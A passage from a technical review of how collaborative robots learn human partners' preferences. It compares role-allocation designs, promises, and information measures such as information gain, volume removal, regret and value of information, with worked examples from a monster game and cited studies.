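*Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) shows how people might respond to such claims. In a series of video clips, online participants had to carry a table out of a room with a robot, clicking buttons to choose which way to rotate it. When the two partners tried to turn it in opposite directions, an adaptable person switched to the robot's way after one disagreement, while a less adaptable one kept insisting. Participants were generally more likely to follow a spoken command from the robot than to switch because it was turning the table the other way.

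If the same is true of roles, a robot that announces "I'll be bait" may get its way more often than one that just starts moving, but it may learn less about whether its partner minded. The study also shows why giving way is ambiguous. A person who stops insisting may have had a weak preference or may be adaptable. Persistent disagreement is stronger evidence of a preference, because it takes the person time and effort.

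Hesitation is harder for the robot to learn from. The actions in Team Space Fortress include waiting, so if the robot takes the bait position first, the person could delay instead of shooting immediately. Under the usual human model, the robot learns almost nothing from this. Suppose delaying by a turn reduces the person's reward from shooting by 5%. At $\beta=0.5$, someone who values shooting at 5 shoots at once with probability 0.53, and someone who values it at 1 does so with probability 0.51. Seeing whether the person delays therefore gives the robot less than a thousandth of a bit of information about how much they value shooting. Real people may well delay jobs they dislike, but the robot can only learn from that if its human model includes reluctance.

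A robot may also have evidence besides the person's actions. In the game that Zhao and colleagues define, the team sees its total reward when an interaction ends. In the monster game, a robot that had taken bait could tell the two types apart by whether the total was 3 or 7, even though the person never had a choice. The robots in the study don't update their beliefs from this total. People working with robots don't normally give their job a score, but asking them afterwards how much they liked it would serve the same purpose. This evidence comes too late for the round just played, but it would keep the robot from repeating the mistake indefinitely.

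Objecting is easy in shared control, where Sadigh and colleagues suggested using commitments as probes. Someone steering a robot arm with a joystick can push the other way as soon as it heads for the wrong cup. The robot's movement takes a little time, but the person can still choose either cup. This works only if the person notices what the robot is doing while it can still turn back, and the robot treats the push as evidence of what the person wants rather than as an error to correct.

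The simulated merge in *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* shows that a partial commitment also lets a robot revise its first impression of its partner. The robot car starts out unsure whether another driver is aggressive, neutral or cooperative. Its probing manoeuvre at first makes "aggressive" more probable, but after further reactions the car settles on "cooperative". It can change its estimate because the merge is not yet over, whereas a final commitment would have given it only one reaction to judge from.

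### A promise that gives the person a choice

A robot can also commit to limits on its future actions, which may help the person express a preference. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) analyses a small game in which a person wants a robot to do either task A or task B. The robot can do one of them immediately. It can promise to do A if the person presses button 1 and B if they press button 2, or the reverse. Or it can let the person press a button without saying what either button does.

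Their robot tries to increase the person's power, measured roughly by how many possible goals the person could reach, rather than to work out which goal the person has. It takes the probability of reaching each goal, raises it to a power $\zeta>1$ so that reliable success counts for more, and adds up the results. The table uses $\zeta=2$ and assumes that the person presses the right button whenever they know which one it is. The last column shows how much a robot that did keep a belief about the person's goal, starting from even odds, would learn from the press.

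| What the robot does | Chance of success if the person wants A | Chance of success if the person wants B | Effective number of goals | Information from the press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does A immediately | 1 | 0 | 1 | No press |
| Promises a task for each button | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 bit |
| Keeps its plan for the buttons secret | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 bits |

The secret plan scores worst, even though the person has two buttons to choose from and the robot intends to respond to their choice. The person doesn't know what the buttons do and can only press one at random, so the robot learns nothing from the press about what they want. A choice is informative only if the person has several actions available and knows how those actions lead to different results.

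In this model, the person judges each button by the worst thing the robot might still do after they press it. Heitzig and Potham say they chose this assumption to give the robot a reason to make promises, not because it is realistic. The result for the secret plan doesn't depend on this assumption, because a person who thinks A and B are equally likely after either press also has no reason to prefer one button.

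At $\zeta=2$, promising beats acting immediately only if the person presses the right button more than about 71% of the time, since $2\times0.71^2\approx1$. When the robot can decide how many options to offer, each leading to a different goal, the best number is about $(e^{\beta}-1)/(\zeta-1)$, or six for $\beta=2$ and $\zeta=2$. With more options, the person makes so many mistakes that their power falls. If there are more goals than buttons, Heitzig and Potham propose that the robot group similar goals and assign each group a plan. A press would then reveal the group but not the exact goal, and would provide at most $\log_2 k$ bits with $k$ buttons.

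Heitzig and Potham (2026) prove a more general result about promises in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. The proof assumes that the robot can bind itself at the start to any plan that doesn't involve chance, and that the person is perfectly rational, thinks the robot might do anything it hasn't ruled out, and doesn't care about promises for their own sake. Under these assumptions, a robot that fully maximizes the person's long-term power loses nothing by promising to follow the plan it would have chosen anyway, and it usually gains because the person can plan around the promise. The proof applies to a single person, and neither paper tests promises on people. In practice, a robot could rarely explain its whole plan, so it would have to choose which parts to promise.

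The same two papers consider a robot that asks for confirmation before it carries out an order. Each confirmation gives the person another chance to correct a mistake before the robot does something final, but it also causes delay. For a person who makes the wrong choice 10% of the time and discounts the future by 1% per step, the 2025 paper finds the robot should ask twice, while the 2026 paper finds it should ask once. The later formula penalizes asking more because it also counts the delay when the person makes no mistakes.

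In these cases, a commitment does harm when it makes people with different preferences respond in the same way before they have shown what they prefer. Finality alone doesn't cause this, since taking a bowl is as final as taking the cup, and a binding promise can help the person show what they want. A reversible commitment can also do harm, because if everyone politely accepts a spoken claim, their responses reveal nothing about their preferences. Finality matters because it can make the loss of information permanent, at least for that round. Some promises also restrict the person's choice: "I'll be bait next time, whatever you do" removes it a round in advance, while "I'll take whichever role you leave" keeps it open.

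### Fixed and adaptive roles

Many systems for dividing work between people and robots were designed for speed, ergonomics or comfort, but they differ in how much a robot could learn from them. In the project description *Influencing Human Robot Teams*, Dorsa Sadigh observes that designers often decide in advance whether the human or the robot will lead, whereas people in successful human teams take, share and give up leadership as the work changes.

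Liu, Hamrick and colleagues (2016), in *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration*, measured how much it helps when a robot adapts to its partner. They analysed data from 196 people who worked with virtual robots in a web browser, clicking on the task they wanted to do next. Some tasks needed only one partner, and others needed both at once. A fixed robot calculated the fastest division of work at the start and changed it only if it became unworkable. A reactive robot replanned each time the person reached a task, and a predictive robot replanned while the person was still on the way.

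Teams with the reactive robot finished 0.52 seconds sooner on average than teams with the fixed robot. Teams with a predictive robot, which inferred the person's destination from their movement, finished another 0.47 seconds sooner, although the robot inferred the wrong destination about 27% of the time. Participants also preferred the more adaptive robots. The person and the robot went for the same task 18.1% of the time with the fixed robot and 8.6% with the predictive one.

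People working with the fixed robot in this study could still click on any remaining task, but the robot ignored what their choice implied. The results therefore show the benefit of using evidence from people's choices, but not what happens when those choices are removed. The study also tested inference about where someone was going next, which is easier than finding out what kind of work they like. Participants earned bonuses for speed, so a click on the nearest task may have reflected the layout more than their tastes.

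*Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) describes cross-training, in which a person and a robot keep their assigned roles for one round and swap them for the next. While the person is doing the robot's job, the robot can infer how they would like that job done. But if the person is told which role to take in each round, swapping doesn't reveal which one they would rather have. In the monster game, for example, they would shoot in one round and be bait in the next, whichever they preferred.

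Leader and follower systems give people more ways to show a preference. In *Adapting to Human Preferences to Lead or Follow in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Noormohammadi-Asl, Ayub and colleagues (2023) describe a mobile robot that helps a person arrange coloured blocks in a pattern. Either partner can pick a task, assign one to the other, or cancel an assignment, and the robot can refuse an assigned task. The robot leads by default, but gives way to a person who wants to lead and does it well. In the study they planned, the robot begins only when the person starts placing the first block. This delay gives people time to assign it work and gives the robot an early sign of whether they want to lead.

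This design also lets the robot learn a preference without obeying it. If the person assigns a task and the robot refuses, the robot has still seen that the person tried to lead. The 2023 evaluation could not show how well this works with ordinary users, because the experimenter played the different types of user. A follow-up study, *To Lead or to Follow?* (2024), tested the system with recruited participants and reports that it improved team performance while taking people's preferences into account.

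*Mutual Adaptation in Human-Robot Co-Transportation with Human Preference Uncertainty* (2025) applies a similar idea to carrying an object together. The robot keeps updating its estimate of how stubborn the person is and uses it to decide when the person should lead. While the person leads, the robot can rearrange its joints without moving its hand, so that it is ready for several paths the person might choose.

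*Dynamic Human-Robot Role Allocation through Entropy-Based Monitoring and LLM Reasoning* (Merlo, Lagomarsino and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest picture of what assigned roles can hide, though its experiment was not designed to measure this. Fourteen people assembled two figures from 14 Tangram pieces with a robot arm. In one condition, the system assigned pieces to both partners. In the other, people placed whichever pieces they liked and told the robot what they wanted from it, and the robot chose its own pieces accordingly.

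With assigned roles, the first two activities were the same for every participant, and each person always placed seven pieces. With free choice, no two of the 14 participants followed the same pattern, and they placed 8.7 pieces on average. An observer who saw only the assigned condition would have learned almost nothing about how these people liked to work. Each person did the task only once in each condition, though, so some of the differences under free choice could be due to chance rather than preference.

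The robot in this system gets preferences from speech, which a language model turns into priorities for the robot's next action. It doesn't infer them from those choices either. The entropy in the title measures the movements of hands and objects, not uncertainty about what the person wants, and helps the system recognise what the person is doing. In the experiment with 14 people, tracking so many pieces was too slow, so the experimenter identified the activities manually.

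Twelve participants preferred the free condition, one preferred assigned roles and one had no preference. The free condition was also faster and less frustrating. Since participants could talk to the robot only in that condition, the experiment can't show how much of the benefit came from choosing their own pieces.

The one person who preferred assigned roles thought the robot seemed to have a strategy, and trusted it. Other studies suggest that this preference is not strange. Liu and colleagues mention earlier evidence that people in manufacturing prefer a robot to take the lead and give instructions when the work is scheduled in advance. Habibian and Losey (2022), in *Encouraging Human Interaction with Robot Teams*, designed robot teams that choose a division of work partly for how easily a human can recognise it. For instance, two robot arms reach for the balls at the far end of a table,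 so it is obvious that the person should take the nearest one. In one comparison, online participants chose these teams over teams designed purely for efficiency 111 times out of 150.

These robots settle on one division of the work and don't change it in response to the person. Habibian and Losey designed them this way to isolate how people respond to robots. Their results are good evidence that people like to know what their job is. But the robots could not have discovered whether someone preferred a different ball, because their planning assumed that the person would take the one they left.

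## Ways to measure how informative an action is

A robot often has several ways to give its partner a choice that would reveal what the partner wants. It might wait, pick up a different object first, or show the person two possible plans and ask which is better. To compare these actions, the robot needs a measure of how much each is likely to reveal. The most common measure is expected information gain, the average reduction in the entropy of the robot's belief. Other measures can rank the same actions differently.

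### The robot's uncertainty and the person's

Expected information gain is the same quantity as *mutual information*, which measures how strongly two unknown things depend on each other. For the person's type $\theta$ and their response $a_H$, it is

$$I(\theta;a_H\mid a_R)=\sum_{\theta,a_H}P(\theta,a_H\mid b,a_R)\,\log_2\frac{P(\theta,a_H\mid b,a_R)}{b(\theta)\,P(a_H\mid b,a_R)}$$

The top of the fraction is the probability of a type and a response occurring together. The bottom is what that probability would be if the response did not depend on the type. In that case the fraction is always 1, so its logarithm is 0 and the response carries no information about the type.

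There are two ways to split the joint probability at the top. If it is written as $P(a_H\mid b,a_R)\,b'(\theta)$, the fraction becomes $b'(\theta)/b(\theta)$, and the sum is the entropy of the belief now minus its average entropy afterwards. This is the expected information gain. If the joint probability is written as $b(\theta)\,P(a_H\mid\theta,a_R)$, the same sum becomes

$$IG(a_R)=H(a_H\mid b,a_R)-\sum_\theta b(\theta)\,H(a_H\mid\theta,a_R)$$

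The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will do. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew the person's type, averaged over the types. An action therefore scores well if the robot can't predict the response now, but could predict it if it knew what the person wanted.

Take the monster game with even odds on the person's type, and suppose the person picks the role they prefer 90% of the time. The robot thinks either role is equally likely, so the first term is 1 bit. Even if the robot knew the person's type, the 10% of mistakes would leave

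$$-0.9\log_2 0.9-0.1\log_2 0.1\approx0.47\text{ bits}$$

The expected gain is the difference between the two terms, 0.53 bits. For a person who never errs, it would be 1 bit. If the robot takes the bait role first, anyone would then shoot, so both terms are 0 and the gain is 0. If the person has no preference and picks at random, both terms are 1 bit and the gain is again 0.

Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, describe the second term as the person's own uncertainty when answering. They argue that a robot maximizing information gain will favour choices that people find easy, without a separate term for ease. Whether it does depends on the robot's model of the person. The second term is equally large for someone who can't decide and for someone who knows exactly what they want but often presses the wrong button. If the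 model treats a hard choice as an easy one, the robot will expect to learn more than it does.

The measure comes from Lindley (1956), *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, which adapted Claude Shannon's work on communication to compare experiments by how much the experimenter can expect to learn from them. In human-robot collaboration, the robot's action is the experiment and the person's response is the result. Lindley intended the measure for experiments that aim to gain knowledge rather than to reach a decision. According to *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration*, he made it part of a general theory of experimental design in 1972, and *Optimal experimental design* (2024) credits José Bernardo with using decision theory to justify it in 1979.

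### Asking people to compare two options

Much of the evidence about these measures comes from *active preference queries*. The robot shows a person two possible movements, the person picks the one they like better, and the robot uses the answer to choose its next question. Researchers usually model the person's reward as a weighted sum of features, such as speed and distance from obstacles, so $\theta$ is now a list of weights. A choice between two options provides at most 1 bit of information.

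Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, chose questions by *volume removal*. A Bayes update multiplies the weight of each possible reward by the probability with which it predicted the answer, and then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1 again. Before the rescaling, the total has shrunk from 1 to $P(a_H\mid b,a_R)$. The volume removed is the part that has disappeared, and its average over the possible answers is

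$$VR(a_R)=1-\sum_{a_H}P(a_H\mid b,a_R)^2$$

In simulated driving, this method learned the reward faster than methods that didn't choose their questions actively. But its formula uses only the robot's predictions of the answer, so it roughly measures the first term of information gain and omits the second.

With two options, volume removal is highest when the robot considers both answers equally likely. Both answers are always equally likely when the options are identical movements, since the person can only pick at random. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) prove in *Asking Easy Questions* that this pointless question gets the highest possible score under volume removal and the lowest under information gain. They suggest that volume removal had worked in practice because the search for a good question usually got stuck on a lower-scoring one that was more useful.

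Volume removal can also overrate questions between nearly identical options. In one of the paper's examples, a robot knows only that a person's preferred speed is somewhere between 0 and 10 metres per second. Asking the person to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 divides the possibilities in half, but hardly anyone could tell the two apart. Suppose the person's reward falls by 1 for every metre per second away from their preferred speed, and $\beta=1$. The question then provides about 0.007 bits, while a choice between 3 and 7, which divides the possibilities at the same point, provides about 0.70 bits. Volume removal gives both questions the top score of 0.5.

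Bıyık and colleagues compared information gain with volume removal in four simulated tasks: an abstract control problem, driving, tossing an object into a basket, and reaching with a robot arm. In each task they simulated 100 people with random reward weights, who answered as the noisily rational model predicts. The questions for both measures came from the same 500,000 random pairs of movements. With information gain, the robot learned the weights faster in all four tasks, and the simulated people made fewer mistakes, especially early on. Adding an "about equal" answer helped volume removal considerably, but information gain still did better. Two random movements are almost never identical, so the difference must have come mainly from pairs that were too close for people to choose between reliably.

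Fifteen people then tried both methods in the driving and tossing simulations, and 12 tried them with a physical Fetch robot. For each task, participants answered 15 questions from each method, in random order and without knowing which method had produced which question. They rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks ($p<0.005$). They said more often with volume removal that they couldn't tell the options apart, but this difference was significant only in the two simulations. At the end of the two simulated tasks, participants compared movements based on what each method had learned, and they preferred the ones from information gain ($p<0.05$). These results support the prediction about ease better than the tests with simulated people do, because the simulated people were programmed to follow the model.

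According to the 2020 article, a robot should watch a demonstration before it asks questions. A demonstration is equally informative whenever it comes, but the robot can choose better questions after seeing one. In simulated driving with volume removal, a robot that started with one demonstration needed 10 questions to reach the accuracy that took 30 questions without one. In a separate test with information gain, watching first was consistently but only slightly better than asking first.

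A weakness of information gain is that the most informative options may be ones nobody wants. In the speed example, the most informative question centred on 5 is a choice between 0 and 10 metres per second, so one option is a robot that doesn't move. *Improving User Experience in Preference-Based Optimization of Reward Functions for Assistive Robots* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2024) tested this by simulating 100 people who each ranked four movements 30 times. When the movements were chosen purely for information gain, their average reward stayed close to zero throughout, so a real user would have seen no sign that the robot was learning.

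Dennler and colleagues' alternative first generates movements similar to those the person has ranked highly, then uses information gain to choose among them. The movements improved as the robot learned. With 8 features, pure information gain estimated the person's preferences slightly better than this combined method, scoring 0.85 against 0.83 on a scale where 1 is best. With 32 features, the combined method did better, scoring 0.52 against 0.37. They also report that users found the combined method easier and more intuitive than the earlier methods.

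### Change in belief and the best case

Another way to compare actions is by how much the person's response should change the robot's belief. The result depends on how the robot measures change. One standard measure is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*:

$$D_{KL}(b'\,\|\,b)=\sum_\theta b'(\theta)\log_2\frac{b'(\theta)}{b(\theta)}$$

*Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023) notes that the divergence, averaged over the possible responses, equals the expected information gain. For a single response, the divergence and the reduction in entropy can differ. Suppose the robot is 90% sure that the person prefers bait, and the person, who errs 10% of the time, chooses to shoot. The robot's belief that the person prefers bait drops to 50%. Entropy rises by 0.53 bits because the robot is less certain than before, but the divergence is 0.74 bits because its belief has changed a great deal. If the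 robot averages over both possible responses before it acts, both measures equal 0.21 bits.

A simpler measure of change is the amount of probability that moves from one type to another:

$$\tfrac12\sum_\theta|b'(\theta)-b(\theta)|$$

This measure can rank actions differently from information gain, even on average. It gives a shift in belief from 50% to 60% the same score as a shift from 90% to 100%, although only the second leaves the robot certain.

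*Best-case entropy* is the entropy that would remain after the most informative response:

$$\min_{a_H}H(b')$$

A robot using this measure picks the action with the lowest value, as the waiting robot in Zhao and colleagues' spaceship game does. The measure is simple because the robot doesn't have to average over responses, but it ignores how likely the best response is.

The table compares the measures in the monster game, using invented behaviour in each row and starting from even odds. In the last row, the person has a 36% chance of saying which role they want and otherwise does nothing that would reveal it.

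| Situation | Volume removal | Information gain | Probability moved | Best-case entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot takes bait at once | 0 | 0 bits | 0 | 1 bit |
| Person chooses, errs 10% of the time | 0.50 | 0.53 bits | 0.40 | 0.47 bits |
| Person chooses, errs 30% of the time | 0.50 | 0.12 bits | 0.20 | 0.88 bits |
| Person chooses at random | 0.50 | 0 bits | 0 | 1 bit |
| Person reveals their type 36% of the time | 0.53 | 0.36 bits | 0.18 | 0 bits |

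Volume removal gives the same score to a fairly reliable person and one who chooses at random. The amount of probability moved is slightly higher for the person who errs 30% of the time than for the person in the last row, who provides three times as much information. Best-case entropy ranks the last row highest, and its score would be no worse if the person revealed their type only once in a thousand rounds. When both responses are equally informative, as in the rows where the person chooses, the best case is also the average case, so best-case entropy ranks the actions in the same order as information gain.

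### Information that would not change the robot's action

Lindley's measure was meant for people who only want to know something, but a robot partner usually has to make a decision. *Active Inference with People* (2026), which covers experiments that adapt to their participants, draws the same distinction and recommends decision theory when the experimenter cares about the outcome.

Suppose the robot already knows that the person prefers bait, but not whether they value it at 5 or 9. If the two are equally likely, the robot has 1 bit of uncertainty. It should shoot either way, so resolving that uncertainty wouldn't help the team. A robot that maximizes information gain might still ask which value is correct.

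*Regret* counts only the uncertainty that affects the robot's decision. It is the reward the team can expect to lose because the robot has to act on its belief:

$$L(b)=\sum_\theta b(\theta)\Big[\max_a R(a;\theta)-R(a_b;\theta)\Big]$$

Here $a_b$ is the action that looks best under the belief $b$. The expected regret reduction is the regret now minus the average regret after the person responds:

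$$\Delta L(a_R)=L(b)-\sum_{a_H}P(a_H\mid b,a_R)\,L(b')$$

In the original monster game, the team earns 5 on average if the robot acts on even odds about the person's type and 6.5 if it knows the type, so the regret is 1.5. If the robot first sees one free choice by a person who errs 10% of the time, it can expect the team to earn 6.1 in the next round. The expected regret reduction is therefore 1.1, which is also the value of that information for a single round.

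Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, use a related measure for preference queries. Instead of calculating an average reduction, their robot looks for a mistake that would be costly. It considers pairs of possible rewards, $\theta_P$ and $\theta_Q$, whose best paths are $P$ and $Q$. It then shows the person the two paths that maximize

$$b(\theta_P)\,b(\theta_Q)\left[\frac{c(P;\theta_Q)}{c(Q;\theta_Q)}+\frac{c(Q;\theta_P)}{c(P;\theta_P)}\right]$$

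where $c$ is the cost of a path under a given reward. The first fraction shows how much worse $P$ would be than $Q$ for a person whose reward is $\theta_Q$, and the second is the reverse. If the same path is best under both rewards, each fraction has its lowest value of 1.

Wilde and colleagues compared this with the information-gain method from 2019, running each experiment 200 times with simulated users who answered 10 questions. In the simple driving task, information gain estimated the weights more accurately, but the two methods learned about equally good paths. In a version with more features, information gain made little progress after the sixth question. By the eighth, the regret method had found a nearly perfect path in about three quarters of the trials. In a third task, a mobile robot had to learn 19 weights describing where a person wanted it to drive. The regret method found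 the best path in nearly all trials after five questions. Both methods estimated the weights poorly, so the robot didn't need accurate weights to find a good path.

The regret questions were also easier to answer. In the simple driving task, the users, who were all simulated, answered them correctly with an average probability of 0.94, compared with 0.84 for the information gain questions. Mistaking one path for another causes high regret only if the user finds one much better than the other, and such paths are easy to tell apart.

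The main practical difficulty is that the robot needs the best path for every reward it considers. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, avoid this by letting the designer decide what counts as similar. The designer supplies a function $f(\theta,\theta')$ that is high when two rewards are alike for the purpose at hand, for instance because they rank movements in the same order. The robot asks the question after which two rewards drawn at random from its belief should be most alike:

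$$\max_{a_R}\sum_{a_H}P(a_H\mid b,a_R)\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta,\theta'\sim b'}\big[f(\theta,\theta')\big]$$

If $f$ is the logarithm of the probability that the new belief gives to $\theta$, this is the same as maximizing information gain. Other choices of $f$ let the robot ignore differences that don't matter.

This is particularly useful when a robot learns in one setting and works in another. In one of their simulations, the robot asked about the movements of one type of arm to learn where a patient wanted a spoon, then had to apply the answers to a different arm. In another, it learned what people considered good writing from comments on a veterinary forum and was tested on a philosophy forum. Their method did better than information gain in both, and in a third, artificial task. The simulated answers agreed with the true reward about 95% of the time, so the experiments don't show how well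 the method works when people answer less reliably.

### Looking further than the next response

All of these measures score an action by the next response, but some actions only yield information later. Suppose a person and a robot are unloading a dishwasher, and the only cup is in a closed lower rack. While the robot pulls out the rack, the person takes a bowl because they can't reach anything else. Taking the bowl reveals nothing, so pulling out the rack has an expected information gain of 0. But on the next turn, the person can choose between a bowl and the cup, and that choice can reveal what they want.

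A multi-step measure adds up the expected gains over a whole sequence of $T$ responses:

$$I(\theta;a_H^1,\dots,a_H^T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\big[IG_t\big]$$

Here $IG_t$ is the gain at step $t$, given the robot's belief at that point. If a person in the monster game errs 10% of the time, their first free choice provides 0.53 bits on average and the second adds 0.21, because it partly repeats information from the first. Computing the best sequence is usually impractical because the robot has to plan a next step for every possible response, so most systems choose one question at a time.

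Regret can be even more short-sighted than information gain. Suppose the robot is 95% sure that the person prefers bait, and should take the bait role only if this probability falls below 62.5%. If the person chooses to shoot once, the probability falls to 68% and the robot's decision stays the same, so the expected regret reduction from watching one more choice is 0. A second such choice would lower the probability to 19%, and the robot should then switch roles. The first observation has an information gain of 0.12 bits, so a robot using that measure would still have some reason to watch.

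In 2019, Bıyık and colleagues claimed that asking the most informative question each time is provably close to the best sequence of questions. The 2020 article withdraws this claim because the proof assumes that earlier answers never make a question more informative, which isn't always true. For example, suppose a person wants their usual dish with probability 0.99, and otherwise one of 32 other dishes, all equally likely. Asking whether the dish they want is among a given 16 of those 32 provides less than 0.05 bits at first, but a full bit if they have just turned down the usual.

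In the same example, a stopping rule that appears in both papers can make the robot stop too early. The rule subtracts a penalty from each question's information gain, and the robot stops when the result is negative for even the best question. If the penalty is 0.09 bits per yes-or-no question, the robot shouldn't ask anything under the rule, because the best first question, about the usual dish, provides only 0.08. But if the answer is no, five more questions identify the dish and provide a bit each. The whole plan provides an average of 0.131 bits, with an average penalty of 0.095, so asking is better than stopping. The proof that the rule is optimal doesn't account for this because it assumes that the robot fixes its later questions in advance.

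### Measures in work from 2025 and 2026

Information gain remains the usual choice. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) uses it to choose questions for rewards represented by neural networks, which have far more parameters than a weighted sum of features. In a comparison of three measures, information gain performed best overall. Disagreement, which favours questions on which plausible rewards predict different answers, came second, and entropy came last. Entropy in this kind of work usually means the robot's uncertainty about the answer, so the result fits the earlier finding that this uncertainty is a poor guide on its own.

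Some researchers now choose the measure according to what the robot will do with its knowledge. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes one measure for learning the reward itself and another for learning to act well. The second measures information about regret rather than the whole reward, and comes with a mathematical limit on how much reward the learner can lose. In simulated grid worlds, each measure did at least as well as earlier methods at its own objective. A robot can also directly measure how much the best plans for different goals differ.

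Research on experimental design is moving towards planning longer sequences of experiments. *Step-DAD* (2025) criticizes the one-step approach for ignoring future experiments and needing too much computation between steps for real-time use. *Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening* (2026) trains a neural network to choose each experiment based on the results so far, with the aim of maximizing the information gained over the whole sequence. A robot could use the same approach to plan several interactions with a person, but the network would need a human model to train on, and its choices would only be as good as that model.

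## What information is worth and what it costs

A robot that waits, asks or probes gives something up, even if it is only time. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the *value of information*: how much more reward the team can expect if the robot learns something before it decides. Let $U(b)$ be the reward the team can expect if the robot decides now, with belief $b$:

$$U(b)=\max_a\sum_\theta b(\theta)\,R(a;\theta)$$

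The value of seeing how the person responds to a robot action $a_R$ is then

$$VOI(a_R)=\sum_{a_H}P(a_H\mid b,a_R)\,U(b')-U(b)$$

For a single decision, the value of information equals the expected reduction in regret. It is measured in units of reward rather than bits, so the robot can compare it directly with the reward lost to a delay or a question. The value can't be negative if the robot is free to ignore what it sees. It is zero if the robot would make the same choice after every possible response.

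### When waiting pays

In the monster game at even odds, the team earns an average of 5 if the robot takes bait at once and 6.5 if it knows the person's type first. The robot can learn the type by waiting a turn, if the person always picks the role they prefer. If the delay reduces the team's average by $c$, waiting yields $6.5-c$, which is better than taking bait at once whenever $c$ is below 1.5.

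Now let $p$ be the probability that the person prefers bait. The robot's best immediate choice is bait up to $p=5/8$ and shooting above it, and the value of waiting, before subtracting its cost, is

$$VOI=\begin{cases}3p & \text{if } p\le 5/8\\ 5-5p & \text{if } p\ge 5/8\end{cases}$$

The 3 and the 5 are the reward the team loses from each of the two possible mistakes. The team's reward falls from 6 to 3 if the robot takes bait when the person wanted it, and from 7 to 2 if the robot shoots when the person wanted to.

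| Probability that the person prefers bait | Entropy | Value of waiting | Value per bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.47 bits | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 1 bit | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 0.625 | 0.95 bits | 1.88 | 1.96 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 bits | 0.50 | 1.07 |

Entropy is highest at even odds, but waiting is most valuable at a belief of 0.625, where the robot has no preference between the two roles. The beliefs 0.1 and 0.9 have equal entropy, and waiting would provide 0.47 bits at either, but the information is worth 0.30 at 0.1 and 0.50 at 0.9.

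This is a problem for a robot that uses a fixed information bonus, waiting whenever $\lambda$ times the expected gain exceeds $c$. If $c=0.4$, the robot should wait at a belief of 0.9 and act at a belief of 0.1. This requires $\lambda$ to be above 0.85 in the first case and below 0.85 in the second, so no single $\lambda$ gets both right. A designer could let $\lambda$ vary with the belief, but would have to work out the value of information to know how.

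People also make mistakes. If the person picks the wrong role with probability $e$, the value of waiting at even odds falls to $1.5-4e$. It reaches zero at $e=0.375$, even though the person's choice still provides about 0.05 bits of information. At that error rate, seeing the person choose bait raises the robot's belief that they want bait only to 0.625, which doesn't give it a reason to change its own choice.

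With a still less reliable person, waiting does harm even if there is no penalty for the delay. The person takes a role while the robot waits, and the robot has to accept whichever one is left. At $e=0.45$ the team earns 4.7 on average, compared with 5 if the robot takes the bait role without waiting. The loss comes from letting an unreliable person make the decision, not from the information itself, since the team would still earn 5 if the robot could watch the choice and then overrule it.

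Waiting is more worthwhile when the same partners play repeatedly. If the person's preference stays fixed over $N$ rounds, the robot has to wait only once and benefits in every round. With a reliable person and even odds, the total benefit is $1.5N$. If the wait subtracts 3 from this total, the robot loses by waiting when there is one round, breaks even with two, and gains with three or more.

If the person's preference can change, the benefit of learning it early eventually stops growing with the number of rounds. Suppose the preference switches with probability 0.1 between rounds. What the robot learns in the first round is worth 1.5 in that round, 1.1 in the next, 0.78 in the one after, and nothing from the eighth round on, so the total levels off at about 4.4 however long they play. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* also allows the preference to change from round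 to round. In that setting, knowledge of how to respond to the person's actions can carry over even when the preference itself does not last.

### Planners that ignore future learning

A simple planner picks the action with the highest expected reward, assuming that its belief will never change. In the monster game at even odds, this assumption means that the planner would face the same decision after waiting, so it values waiting at $5-c$ and taking bait at 5. It therefore never waits, however small the cost $c$ is and however much the person would reveal.

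*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* uses a different shortcut, called QMDP or hindsight optimization, which it credits to Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*. QMDP assumes that the robot will know the hidden state completely after its next action, whatever that action is:

$$Q(b,a)=\sum_\theta b(\theta)\,Q^*(a;\theta)$$

Here $Q^*(a;\theta)$ is the value of taking action $a$ now and then acting perfectly with full knowledge of $\theta$. For waiting in the monster game, this gives $6.5-c$, so a QMDP robot waits if $c$ is below 1.5. But it would wait even if the person had left the room. Because it would learn nothing, it would face the same decision on every turn and keep waiting forever.

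| Planner | Value of waiting if the person then shows their preference | Value of waiting if the robot learns nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes its belief won't change | $5-c$ | $5-c$ |
| QMDP | $6.5-c$ | $6.5-c$ |
| Exact POMDP solution | $6.5-c$ | $5-c$ |

Only the exact solution distinguishes the two situations, because it computes what the robot would believe after each response and what it would do next.

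The 2015 paper says that a QMDP system never tries to gather information, which is true in the sense that the system never accepts a larger penalty for an action because it is informative. In the tiger problem, for example, suppose the agent could also stand still for a penalty of 0.5. QMDP assigns a value of $10-1=9$ to listening and $10-0.5=9.5$ to standing still, so the agent would stand still forever.

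The paper defends the shortcut for software that helps someone steer a robot. The person gives input constantly, so the robot learns about the goal without having to seek information. The method is fast enough for continuous movement, and it spares people questions they would probably find frustrating. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) adds that the robot will not oppose the user just to see how they react. But when there are roles to fill, the assumption that information will keep arriving can fail, because the robot's own choice may stop the flow of information.

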